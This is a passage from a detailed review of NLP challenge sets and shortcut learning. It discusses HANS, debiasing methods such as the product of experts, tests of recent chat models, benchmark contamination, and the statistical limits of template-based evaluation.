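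ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap on the two sets with phrases added to the hypothesis. The low scores on these sets were therefore little evidence of what ESIM could learn. But the added phrase is the same in every example, so ESIM may have learned only to ignore those few words and could still be relying on word overlap everywhere else.

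ESIM treats each word as a unit and can't recognize a misspelled one. To test whether this explained its trouble adapting to spelling errors, Liu and colleagues built a version that also takes letters as input, but it adapted no better. The result for long premises is less informative, because before the extra training ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on them than on the original test set.

The set on numbers contains pairs such as a premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and a hypothesis that he has less than 750. ESIM closed the gap after training on 100 examples, but it surely did not learn arithmetic from them. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these are labeled "neutral". Three simple rules based on patterns like this were enough to score over 80%. The challenge set also had a shortcut, and learning it lowered ESIM's accuracy on MNLI.

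Something similar may have happened with SQuAD. After training on 400 examples, a question-answering model called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost accuracy on ordinary paragraphs. The distracting sentence always comes last, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore the end of the paragraph.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this suspicion by shuffling the sentences in each paragraph. They fine-tuned a small language model on 700 of the paragraphs with the distracting sentence at the end. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 63.6% to 74.6% on such paragraphs, but only from 61.6% to 67.0% on the shuffled ones, so about half of the gain seems to depend on the sentence's position. On TriviaQA, a separate question set, the score fell from 42.4% to 40.5%.

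We can't learn much from inoculation when nearly every example in a challenge set has the same label. Liu and colleagues left out Naik's set of opposites because a model could "adapt" to it by always answering "contradiction". Inoculation also seems less reliable for diagnosing a weak model than for diagnosing missing data. A model that improves quickly has shown that it can learn to handle the examples somehow, but one that improves slowly may just need more of them.

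### A few hundred altered sentences

The HANS experiment used 30,000 examples but did not establish how many a model needs. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used at most 1,215, which they made from MNLI sentences instead of HANS templates.

Extra training can help distinguish between two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. If BERT already represents sentence structure but did not learn from MNLI to use it for NLI, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its results on several others. If BERT lacks this information, it will need many examples of each construction.

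Their most successful method takes an MNLI hypothesis, such as *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos*, and swaps its subject and object to get *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*. The original becomes the premise, the swapped version becomes the hypothesis, and the label is "neutral". A program generates these pairs without checking them, so some sentences are odd and some labels are wrong. For example, *The buyer met the seller* implies *The seller met the buyer*, so "neutral" is the wrong label for that pair. The table shows BERT's average accuracy over 15 training runs for each amount of added data, and over 100 runs for MNLI alone.

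| HANS examples | MNLI alone | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment: subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-entailment: prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Non-entailment: relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Non-entailment: conjunctions | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Non-entailment: passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All lexical overlap non-entailments | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
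| All subsequence non-entailments | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent non-entailments | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| All lexical overlap entailments | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

Adding 405 examples, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments from 28% to 71%. BERT also improved on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which the added examples did not target. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding sentences with shuffled words and random labels made no reliable difference, so BERT had not simply learned to predict entailment less often for pairs that share their words.

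Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had most of the information and needed only a little extra training to use it. The table supports this for lexical overlap, but the last row makes the gain look less impressive, because BERT also accepted fewer true entailments. Averaged over both labels, its accuracy on lexical overlap rose from 62% to 75%, a gain of 13 points, compared with 45 points on the non-entailment examples alone.

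Passives are again the exception. With 1,215 added examples, accuracy on the non-entailed ones rose from 1% to 13%, but accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 100% to 67%. The average therefore fell from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 40%. Even adding passive sentences to the training data didn't help BERT with the non-entailed passives, so Min and colleagues think that BERT may not represent passives well enough for a few examples to help. Accuracy on the constituent non-entailments also barely improved, perhaps because they depend on the meaning of words like *unless*, which a model can't learn from examples that swap the subject and object.

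### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

Another approach leaves the training data alone and changes the loss. Two groups published the same idea within weeks of each other: He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. First, they train a deliberately limited model that can use only the shortcut, for instance one that receives only measures of how many words the two sentences share. Then they freeze this model and train the main one alongside it. During training, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to one:

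p̂(label) = p(label) · b(label) / Σ p(k) · b(k)

Here b is the shortcut model's probability, p is the main model's, and the sum runs over all labels k. The loss depends on the combined probability p̂, but training adjusts only the main model. For testing, the researchers use the main model alone. The method is called a *product of experts*.

Take the premise *The doctors visited the lawyer* and the hypothesis *The lawyer visited the doctors*, where the correct label is neutral. The words are all the same, so the shortcut model strongly favors entailment. With invented numbers:

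| Label | Shortcut model, b | Main model, p | b × p | Combined, p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.947 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 1.000 |

In ordinary training, the loss on this pair would be −ln 0.30, or 1.2. With the product, it is −ln 0.032, or about 3.5, so moving the main model away from entailment can reduce the loss by much more.

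If the probabilities are the same but the pair is a true entailment, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69, and the combined loss is −ln 0.947, or 0.05. The main model learns almost nothing from this example because the shortcut model already predicts the correct label.

A simplified calculation shows why this can cancel out a shortcut. Each training example pushes the main model toward the correct label with a strength of 1 minus the combined probability of that label. Suppose 89 of 100 pairs with complete word overlap are entailments, which is about the proportion in MNLI, and the other two labels are merged into "non-entailment". If the shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 0.89 and an undecided main model gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.89. The entailments then push toward entailment with a total strength of 89 × 0.11, and the non-entailments push equally hard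 the other way, with 11 × 0.89, so word overlap alone doesn't move the main model toward entailment. In ordinary training, the pushes would be 89 × 0.5 and 11 × 0.5, a net push toward entailment.

If the shortcut model is certain and right, the main model learns nothing from the example, but if the shortcut model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual. Because the main model in effect learns from fewer examples, He and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

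A simpler way to discourage a shortcut is to give less weight to examples that the shortcut model gets right. Clark and colleagues found that this failed when they gave each MNLI hypothesis an extra token that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The shortcut model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were all about the same. The product of experts could still correct for the token.

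But the product also has a weakness, because its mathematical justification assumes that, given the label, the shortcut features are independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed when the first one was unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to cancel out the shortcut model's predictions. When it was then used alone at test time, it was biased against the label suggested by the first token, giving it an average probability of only 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

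To solve this, they let the main model set the shortcut model's weight for each example, which brought the average to 34.5%. But on some other datasets, the main model sometimes set the weight to zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty to discourage this. They had no suitable development data for choosing the size of the penalty, so they chose it using the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

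Min and colleagues compare several methods on HANS, including a product of experts by Mahabadi and Henderson. All of these use BERT.

| Method | Entailment: lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent | Non-entailment: lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96%, 99%, 99% | 28%, 5%, 13% | 57% |
| 1,215 swapped sentences (Min and colleagues) | 77%, 85%, 97% | 73%, 23%, 18% | 62% |
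| He and colleagues | 77%, 71%, 76% | 71%, 41%, 61% | 66% |
| Mahabadi and Henderson | 94%, 96%, 98% | 62%, 19%, 30% | 67% |
| Clark and colleagues, with the penalty | 68%, 84%, 81% | 77%, 45%, 60% | 69% |

Most of the large gains on non-entailments came with losses on entailments. Mahabadi and Henderson's method mostly avoided this, but it gained less on the subsequence and constituent cases. Every method beat ordinary training, but none came close to solving HANS.

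In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI three times in the ordinary way and three times with a product of experts. The product of experts raised accuracy on non-entailments from 9.5% to 54.3% for lexical overlap cases, from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequence cases, and from 5.3% to 29.0% for constituent cases. Accuracy on entailments stayed above 97%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

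The 54.3% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so a single run could easily score near 35% or 75%. The starting point was also unusually low. The study of 100 BERT models found an average of 28% on these examples, and the UNMASK experiments used different training settings. The product of experts clearly helped, but three runs are too few to say by how much.

Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their test of editing shortcuts out of examples on the retrained models. The product of experts reduced the effect of the edits by about 52% on average, again with wide variation, so roughly half of the measured reliance remained. Another method fine-tuned BERT on data in which each shortcut feature appeared equally often with every label. It reduced the effect more, by 62%, but scored lower on HANS overall, at 57% compared with 64% for the product of experts.

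### Shortcuts that nobody has named

All of these methods begin with a suspected shortcut. Min and colleagues swapped subjects and objects because they knew that BERT ignored word order on HANS. Clark and colleagues gave their shortcut model for HANS features based on shared words. A good score afterwards shows that training can weaken a known shortcut, but the model may have others that neither the training nor the test covers. For their own method, He and colleagues claim only that it guards against known biases.

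One partial answer is to restrict what the shortcut model can read without specifying which cue it should use. He et al. tried a version of BERT that received only the hypothesis, and a model that received both sentences without their word order. The hypothesis-only model could learn cues such as *nobody* and *sleeping* without anyone specifying them. But a weak model also learns useful information. The model without word order scored 66.1% on MNLI, and some of that accuracy must come from word meanings. Training the main model not to rely on what the weak model learned may discard good evidence along with the shortcut.

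UNMASK automates the search. It gave GPT-4o small batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A program then checked which patterns predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. Ten patterns passed, including three measures of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and hypotheses much longer than their premises.

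The search found the best-known shortcuts in MNLI, which is encouraging. But researchers had written about them for years before GPT-4o's release, so the model's training data may well have included descriptions of them. A dataset with lesser-known flaws would be a harder test.

The team also applied the method to online comments labeled as toxic or not, where a classifier may treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Without using the dataset's identity labels, the search found patterns for six of the eight labeled groups, but missed *male* and *female*. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that their method can find only patterns that a simple true-or-false rule can express. If a model relied on the topic or style of a text, the search and the training that follows would probably both miss that shortcut.

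## Do newer and larger models still fail?

The best-known failures on challenge sets involve models from 2016 to 2019. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), who helped build SNLI and MNLI, objects to citing these failures as if they described current systems. He calls this mistake underclaiming, the opposite of hype.

His main example is the SQuAD test in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph. They published it in 2017, before BERT, but in 2020 Linzen cited it for a claim about "current deep learning systems". By then, newer models were much better at ignoring the extra sentence, as these F1 scores show:

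| Model | Year | Original paragraphs | Most harmful added sentence | Random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. Yet newer models can behave very differently. On one set of commonsense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar architecture, scored 96%.

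Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make three things clear:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is much less capable than the best current models
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one

In the original HANS experiments, BERT, a 2018 model fine-tuned on MNLI, failed on sentence pairs written to expose three suspected heuristics. Later models have to be tested separately to find out whether they fail in the same way.

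### Fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues checked which of the usual tests were still hard. They collected combinations of training and test data from 177 papers and kept 101. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5), ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

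The table compares some of their results with earlier ones. The last column gives the best score by any model that reached at least 85% on ordinary test data, so scores in different rows may come from different models. The HANS scores are averages over both labels.

| Challenge set | Earlier score | Best score, Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One replaced word (Glockner and colleagues) | 65.6% (ESIM) | 97.9% |
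| Hard part of matched MNLI | 64.1% (best of three models) | 88.4% |
| Hard part of SNLI | 72.7% (best of three models) | 85.5% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 75.8% (BERT, smaller) | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 59.1% (BERT, smaller) | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 52.7% (BERT, smaller) | 70.3% |
| PAWS, Quora questions | 33.5% (BERT) | 50.9% |

The test set made by replacing one word in a sentence is no longer much of a challenge. Models also do much better on the Hard parts of MNLI and SNLI than they did in 2018. On HANS, the best models nearly solved the lexical overlap cases but still did poorly on the subsequence and constituent cases.

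The paper's main results also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right. The three heuristics have equal numbers of examples, so even a model with the best score on each would average only 80%. The 98.9% seems to be the lexical overlap score repeated. In the appendix, the three best scores come from three different models, all fine-tuned on SNLI.

A score of 71% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that labeled every entailment correctly could reach it by getting only 42% of the non-entailments right.

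Size alone doesn't explain the progress on lexical overlap. A DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 98.5%, almost as high as the best T5 model with 11 billion. This fits evidence from Tu and colleagues that better pretraining helps a model learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic.

PAWS remained very hard. A program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% on its Quora pairs, well above the best model's score.

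On SQuAD with distracting sentences, the best model scored 84 to 85, about nine points below its score on the original paragraphs. In 2017, ReasoNet had lost 31 to 42 points. Gupta and colleagues removed some unaltered questions from the published test files, so the two results may not be exactly comparable, but the improvement is too large for that to matter much.

They also count ANLI as unsolved, because the best scores on its three parts were between 50% and 66%. People wrote its NLI examples while trying to fool a model, and its test sections consist mostly of attempts that succeeded. Bowman argues that the absolute score on such a set means very little, because someone can collect enough of any imperfect model's mistakes to make a test on which it scores zero. One could even do this to a careful human, since people disagree about some NLI labels. This objection applies less to HANS,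 because McCoy and colleagues chose its templates to test particular heuristics and did not select examples that a model had failed.

Better training data may help on the sets that are still hard. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the largest T5 model on WANLI, an NLI dataset that people and a language model wrote together. The model scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test data and, by their criterion, did not fail on any part of HANS. But the criterion was the difference between the two scores, so with a WANLI score this low, a model could pass with a HANS score not far above the 70% that the SNLI models reached.

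### Simple tests, small edits and bad attacks

The same models did worse on CheckList's simple tests than on ordinary data. After fine-tuning on Quora question pairs, all 19 scored above 89% on ordinary test pairs. But each scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests, and on seven of the tests no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but on several tests accuracy fell by about 10 points from one size to the next larger one.

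Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on contrast sets, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Its consistency was much higher than in the 2020 results on four of the datasets, including film reviews. On the yes-or-no reading questions, it had better ordinary accuracy than the 2020 model without a matching gain in consistency. Asking it to explain its reasoning did not raise consistency on any of the datasets.

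Some failures turn out to be faults in the test. Many papers use programs that alter words in an example until the model changes its answer, and they count every changed answer as a success for the program. Gupta and colleagues counted a success only if all of these conditions held:

1. The model's new answer was wrong.
2. The alteration had not changed the correct label.
3. A classifier trained to detect altered text did not flag it.

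TextFooler, a program that alters examples to fool models, had a 94.9% success rate against the largest GPT-2 model on MNLI, but this fell to 6% when a detector was used. The drop somewhat exaggerates the problem because the detector had been trained on TextFooler's own output. But the altered examples also had unreliable labels. According to GPT-4, which served as the judge, three of the five programs changed the correct label of MNLI examples about 40% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a human on only 80% to 84% of the MNLI examples they compared, but the same person found 35% of TextFooler's altered MNLI pairs too garbled or ambiguous to label.

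### Chat models on HANS

People now mostly prompt large models instead of fine-tuning them. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight such models, including GPT-4, on 3,000 HANS examples for each heuristic and 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs. They tried prompts with no examples, with three solved MNLI examples, and with an instruction to think step by step. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and on the HANS non-entailments for three of the models.

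| Model and prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 83.9% | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemini-Pro, three examples | 77.9% | 92.9% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Gemini-Pro, step by step | 72.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
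| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, step by step | 60.3% | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% |

GPT-4 also got more than 90% of the entailments right with each of these prompts, so it wasn't just rejecting every pair. Without examples in the prompt, its accuracy, averaged over both labels, was about 85% on subsequence pairs and 88% on constituent pairs, well above the best fine-tuned models of Gupta and colleagues.

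Giving LLaMA2-Chat-70B three ordinary MNLI examples did not change its MNLI accuracy, but the model then labeled nearly every HANS pair an entailment. The examples seem to have encouraged the heuristics, though a different set of three might have had a different effect.

A model can also score near zero on HANS non-entailments without relying on a heuristic, by answering "entailment" to almost everything, whether or not the sentences share their words. ChatGLM3-6B probably did this. With three examples, it got every HANS non-entailment wrong and every entailment right, and it scored only 35.6% on MNLI, close to the third that a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

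Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning. Their results support this for the three LLaMA2 models when the prompt contains examples. Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments was 75% for the smallest model, 49% for the middle one and 4% for the largest. Without examples, the largest LLaMA2 model did about as well as the smallest on lexical overlap and better on the other two heuristics. GPT-4, the most accurate model on MNLI, was also among the least affected by the heuristics.

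They also conclude that step-by-step prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts. But such a prompt helped GPT-4 on constituent pairs and hurt it on subsequence pairs. The written reasoning can repeat the mistake. In one example, the premise was that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers. Gemini-Pro treated this as the same as the professor recommending them, and so output "entailment".

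The prompt can matter as much as the model. Gupta and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B with examples in the prompt, and it scored 50.0% on each part of HANS, the same score a model gets by always giving the same answer. Yuan and colleagues gave a Mistral-7B model three examples, and it averaged 85% on lexical overlap, 66% on subsequence and 60% on constituent pairs. The two teams may have used different versions of the model as well as different prompts.

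All eight models date from about 2023, so by Bowman's standard these results describe only models of that period. GPT-4 scored 73.5% on subsequence pairs and 100% on lexical overlap, but a 2026 model could do better on the first or worse on the second.

### Word overlap inside newer models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for signs that shared words influence a model's internal vectors. They used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase with different wording, and a distractor that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. For example, the original might be *The dog chased the cat*, the paraphrase *The cat fled with the dog behind it*, and the distractor *The cat chased the dog*.

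Let *d* be the distance between the vectors of two sentences. A model succeeds if:

d(original, paraphrase) < min [ d(original, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor) ]

The researchers measured this at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and of two models built to represent the meaning of sentences, Qwen3-Embedding and KaLM. Shared words misled all of them to some extent, and the effect weakened in the later layers but did not disappear. The two specialized models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but they struggled when it changed only a property, such as a color, or who did what to whom.

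This result matters for search engines that find documents by comparing vectors, but it is weaker evidence about a model's answers. A chat model doesn't have to answer an NLI question by measuring the distance between two sentences, and it could use word-order information that this measure misses. The study also didn't include any of the largest commercial models, whose internal vectors are not public.

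### When the test may be in the training data

Running HANS on the latest models would not settle the matter, because HANS has been public since 2019. Developers train large models on huge amounts of web text, which may include its examples, its templates and articles explaining why the obvious answers are wrong. A high score could then partly reflect memory. If a model remembers the answers to half of a test and gets 60% of the other half right by its own reasoning, its score is:

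0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

Templates partly address memorization because a program can fill them with new words. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems, into templates and changes the names and numbers. A model that has only memorized the original answer will then usually be wrong.

After extra training on some HANS templates, BERT got new sentences from those templates right but failed on some templates it hadn't seen. If a newer model's training data include HANS, new sentences from the same templates might be no harder for it than the published ones. A better test would use new constructions as well as new words.

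Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made small edits to existing questions instead. GPT-4o made the edits, such as adding a spelling mistake, a passive verb, a negation or a casual style, and people checked them. Each of the six tasks had about 100 edited questions for each kind of change. The researchers tested three older fine-tuned models, three chat models, and two models trained to reason at length before answering, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

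They measured how often an edit changed whether a model was right. Let *o* be 1 if the model got the original question right and 0 if not, and let *m* be the same for the edited question. With *N* questions, the score is:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |m − o|

A lower score is better. These are the averages over all kinds of edit for four of the tasks:

| Task | BERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
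| Finding names in a text | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 12.7 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| GSM8K math problems | not tested | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Following detailed instructions | not tested | 10.8 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

By this measure, the reasoning models were no more stable than BERT at finding names. But U also rises when an edit turns a wrong answer into a right one. In the names task, models often did better after the researchers replaced English names with names from other regions, and these improvements raised U. A chat model may also answer differently when asked the same question twice, which would raise U even without an edit.

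The math problems give the clearest evidence about memory. Otmakhova and colleagues found that most edits had little effect on GPT-5, with scores between 0 and 4. However, these edits left the correct answer unchanged, so a model that remembered the answer could still give it. Only some of the negations changed the answer, and negation gave by far the highest scores: 7 for GPT-5, 9 for DeepSeek R1 and 15 for GPT-4o. The researchers see this as a sign of memorization, but the models may instead have misread the negation. Testing the problems with new numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

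Larger models weren't always more stable on these problems. Llama 3.1's average score improved from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, but worsened to 5.5 with 405 billion. Its negation scores at those sizes were 22, 17 and 18.

### Walking to the car wash

The most recent tests target shortcuts that have little to do with shared words. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many chat models recommended walking. The short distance suggests this answer, but the car has to be at the car wash.

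Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that answering "drive" isn't proof of good reasoning either, because a model might choose the more cautious option every time, so they paired each question with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. HANS includes entailments for a similar reason.

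Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it does so when the requirement is absent. The researchers define:

selectivity = p_A − p_R

paired accuracy = ½ [ p_A + (1 − p_R) ]

A model that always chooses the cautious option has a p_A of 1, but its selectivity is 0 and its paired accuracy is 50%.

Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of short scenarios that differ by only a few words. Five people judged each scenario, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each scenario. They tested ten models, using versions available by July 2026. The table gives results for some of them.

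| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 70.5% |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but in 18% of its answers to the altered versions it still acted as if the requirement applied. Every model made this kind of mistake more often than it missed a real requirement. The human scores are slightly inflated because the same judgments were also used to select the scenarios. Even so, several models came close to the human scores, a much better result than BERT's on HANS.

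Models still made the original car-wash mistake. When something had to be physically present at the destination, the ten models chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

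Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven models with public parameters. A model that applied the requirement that the car be at the car wash should prefer driving at every distance. Instead, each model's preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The need for the car only shifted this preference toward driving across all distances. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 meters away and switched to driving at some point between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 meters away.

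These curves describe how the answers vary, not the computation inside the model, and the experiment did not include the strongest commercial models. CORE-100 included some of them, but a model trained on the viral question might answer similar questions more cautiously as a result. The paired versions partly control for this, because a model that always answers "drive" will get the gift-card question wrong.

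Changing the prompt rarely helped. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four of the models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions for achieving the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt gave a statistically reliable improvement, raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's answers when the requirement applied, but it made the model choose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often when the requirement was absent.

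## What can a challenge set prove?

A challenge-set score is a count of right and wrong answers. People use such scores to support four different conclusions:

- The model failed because it uses a particular shortcut.
- The model failed because it lacks an ability, such as working out who did what to whom.
- The model passed because it has learned the rule.
- The model passed, so it will be reliable in use.

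Hupkes and colleagues point out that a test's purpose affects which conclusions its result can support. A test of whether a translation program will cope with messy web text needs sentences like those its users will write. But sentences that nobody would write can still test whether a model learned a task in the intended way, because a model with the right rule should handle those too.

### Could the model have made the same errors without the shortcut?

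A failure is evidence for a shortcut only if a model without the shortcut would have been less likely to fail in the same way. Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(errors | shortcut) / P(errors | no shortcut)

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model uses the lexical overlap heuristic, and that it would fail a certain template 90% of the time if it did. If it would fail only 10% of the time without the heuristic, a failure raises the probability that it uses the heuristic to 90%. But if the sentences are so unusual that it would fail 60% of the time without the heuristic, the same failure raises the probability only to 60%.

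The kind of error a model makes is often better evidence of why it fails than the number of errors. If the HANS sentences were simply confusing, BERT should have made mistakes on both labels, but nearly all its mistakes were on the non-entailments. When Naik and colleagues added a phrase containing *not* to MNLI hypotheses, accuracy fell, as it would if models treated negation as a sign of contradiction. But the wrong answers didn't fit that explanation.

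A challenge set can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same errors on it, however many examples it contains, because the results are equally likely under both (a likelihood ratio of 1). On HANS, for example, the lexical overlap heuristic alone predicts the same errors as all three heuristics together.

More examples strengthen the evidence only if their errors have separate causes. Ten independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would turn even odds into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one unusual phrase in a template caused all ten, they count as a single failure and the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1.

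### Thirty templates and 30,000 sentences

HANS has 15,000 non-entailments, but they come from only 15 templates. BERT got 12.1% of them right on average. If we treat every pair as independent, the standard error of this figure is tiny:

√(0.121 × 0.879 / 15,000) ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points

BERT's scores on the 15 templates range from 0% to about 50%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. If we treat each template as one observation, the standard error is 15 times larger:

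15.7 / √15 ≈ 4.1 percentage points

The smaller figure estimates how much BERT's score might change if a program filled the same 15 templates with new words. The larger one is more relevant to how BERT handles other constructions on which the heuristics fail. For that purpose, the 15,000 pairs provide about as much information as 65 independent ones, and two standard errors either side of the average give a range from about 4% to 20%.

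Even 20% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so BERT clearly failed. Comparisons between models are less certain. SPINN, the model that receives a parse of each sentence, averaged 6.1% on the same templates, half of BERT's score. That difference is about 18 times its standard error when each sentence pair is treated as an independent observation, but only 1.6 times when each template is, which is too little to be confident that BERT would also do better on new constructions. Each model beat the other on seven templates, and they tied on passives.

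The template figure is only a rough guide. McCoy and colleagues chose their templates rather than drawing them at random from English, and the sentences within a template aren't all alike. For their human experiment, they divided HANS into 114 categories, for example by counting *believed*, *thought* and *assumed* separately. Neither standard error covers the large differences between training runs of the same model.

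Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand test examples are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A template set can easily reach either size, but if most of its examples repeat the same few constructions, its results will be less precise than its size suggests.

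### When people disagree with the label

Any model may fail an item if the answer key is wrong. BLiMP's labels come from its templates, and Warstadt and colleagues had people judge only a small sample of the pairs. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined the individual judgments in that sample, which covers 348 pairs with about 20 judges each. For 19 of the pairs (5.5%), at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. In one of these pairs, exactly half chose the intended sentence, *James is pleasant to flee from*, over *James is apt to flee from*.

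Such pairs matter most when scores are high. A model with 90% accuracy on this sample makes about 35 errors, and up to 19 of those answers could match the choice of at least half of the judges. Tang and Qu don't call the labels wrong, because dialect differences or sentences that are only partly acceptable could also explain the votes. Disagreement seems to be more common in NLI. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which 20% of the examples from several datasets were significantly ambiguous.

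Human judges are slow and expensive, but language models could check the labels instead. Tang and Qu tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, using two methods. In the *choice* method, a model picked the better sentence of each pair, and the researchers flagged the pair if the model picked the unintended one. In the *rating* method, the model rated each sentence on its own from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged the pair unless the intended sentence got the higher rating.

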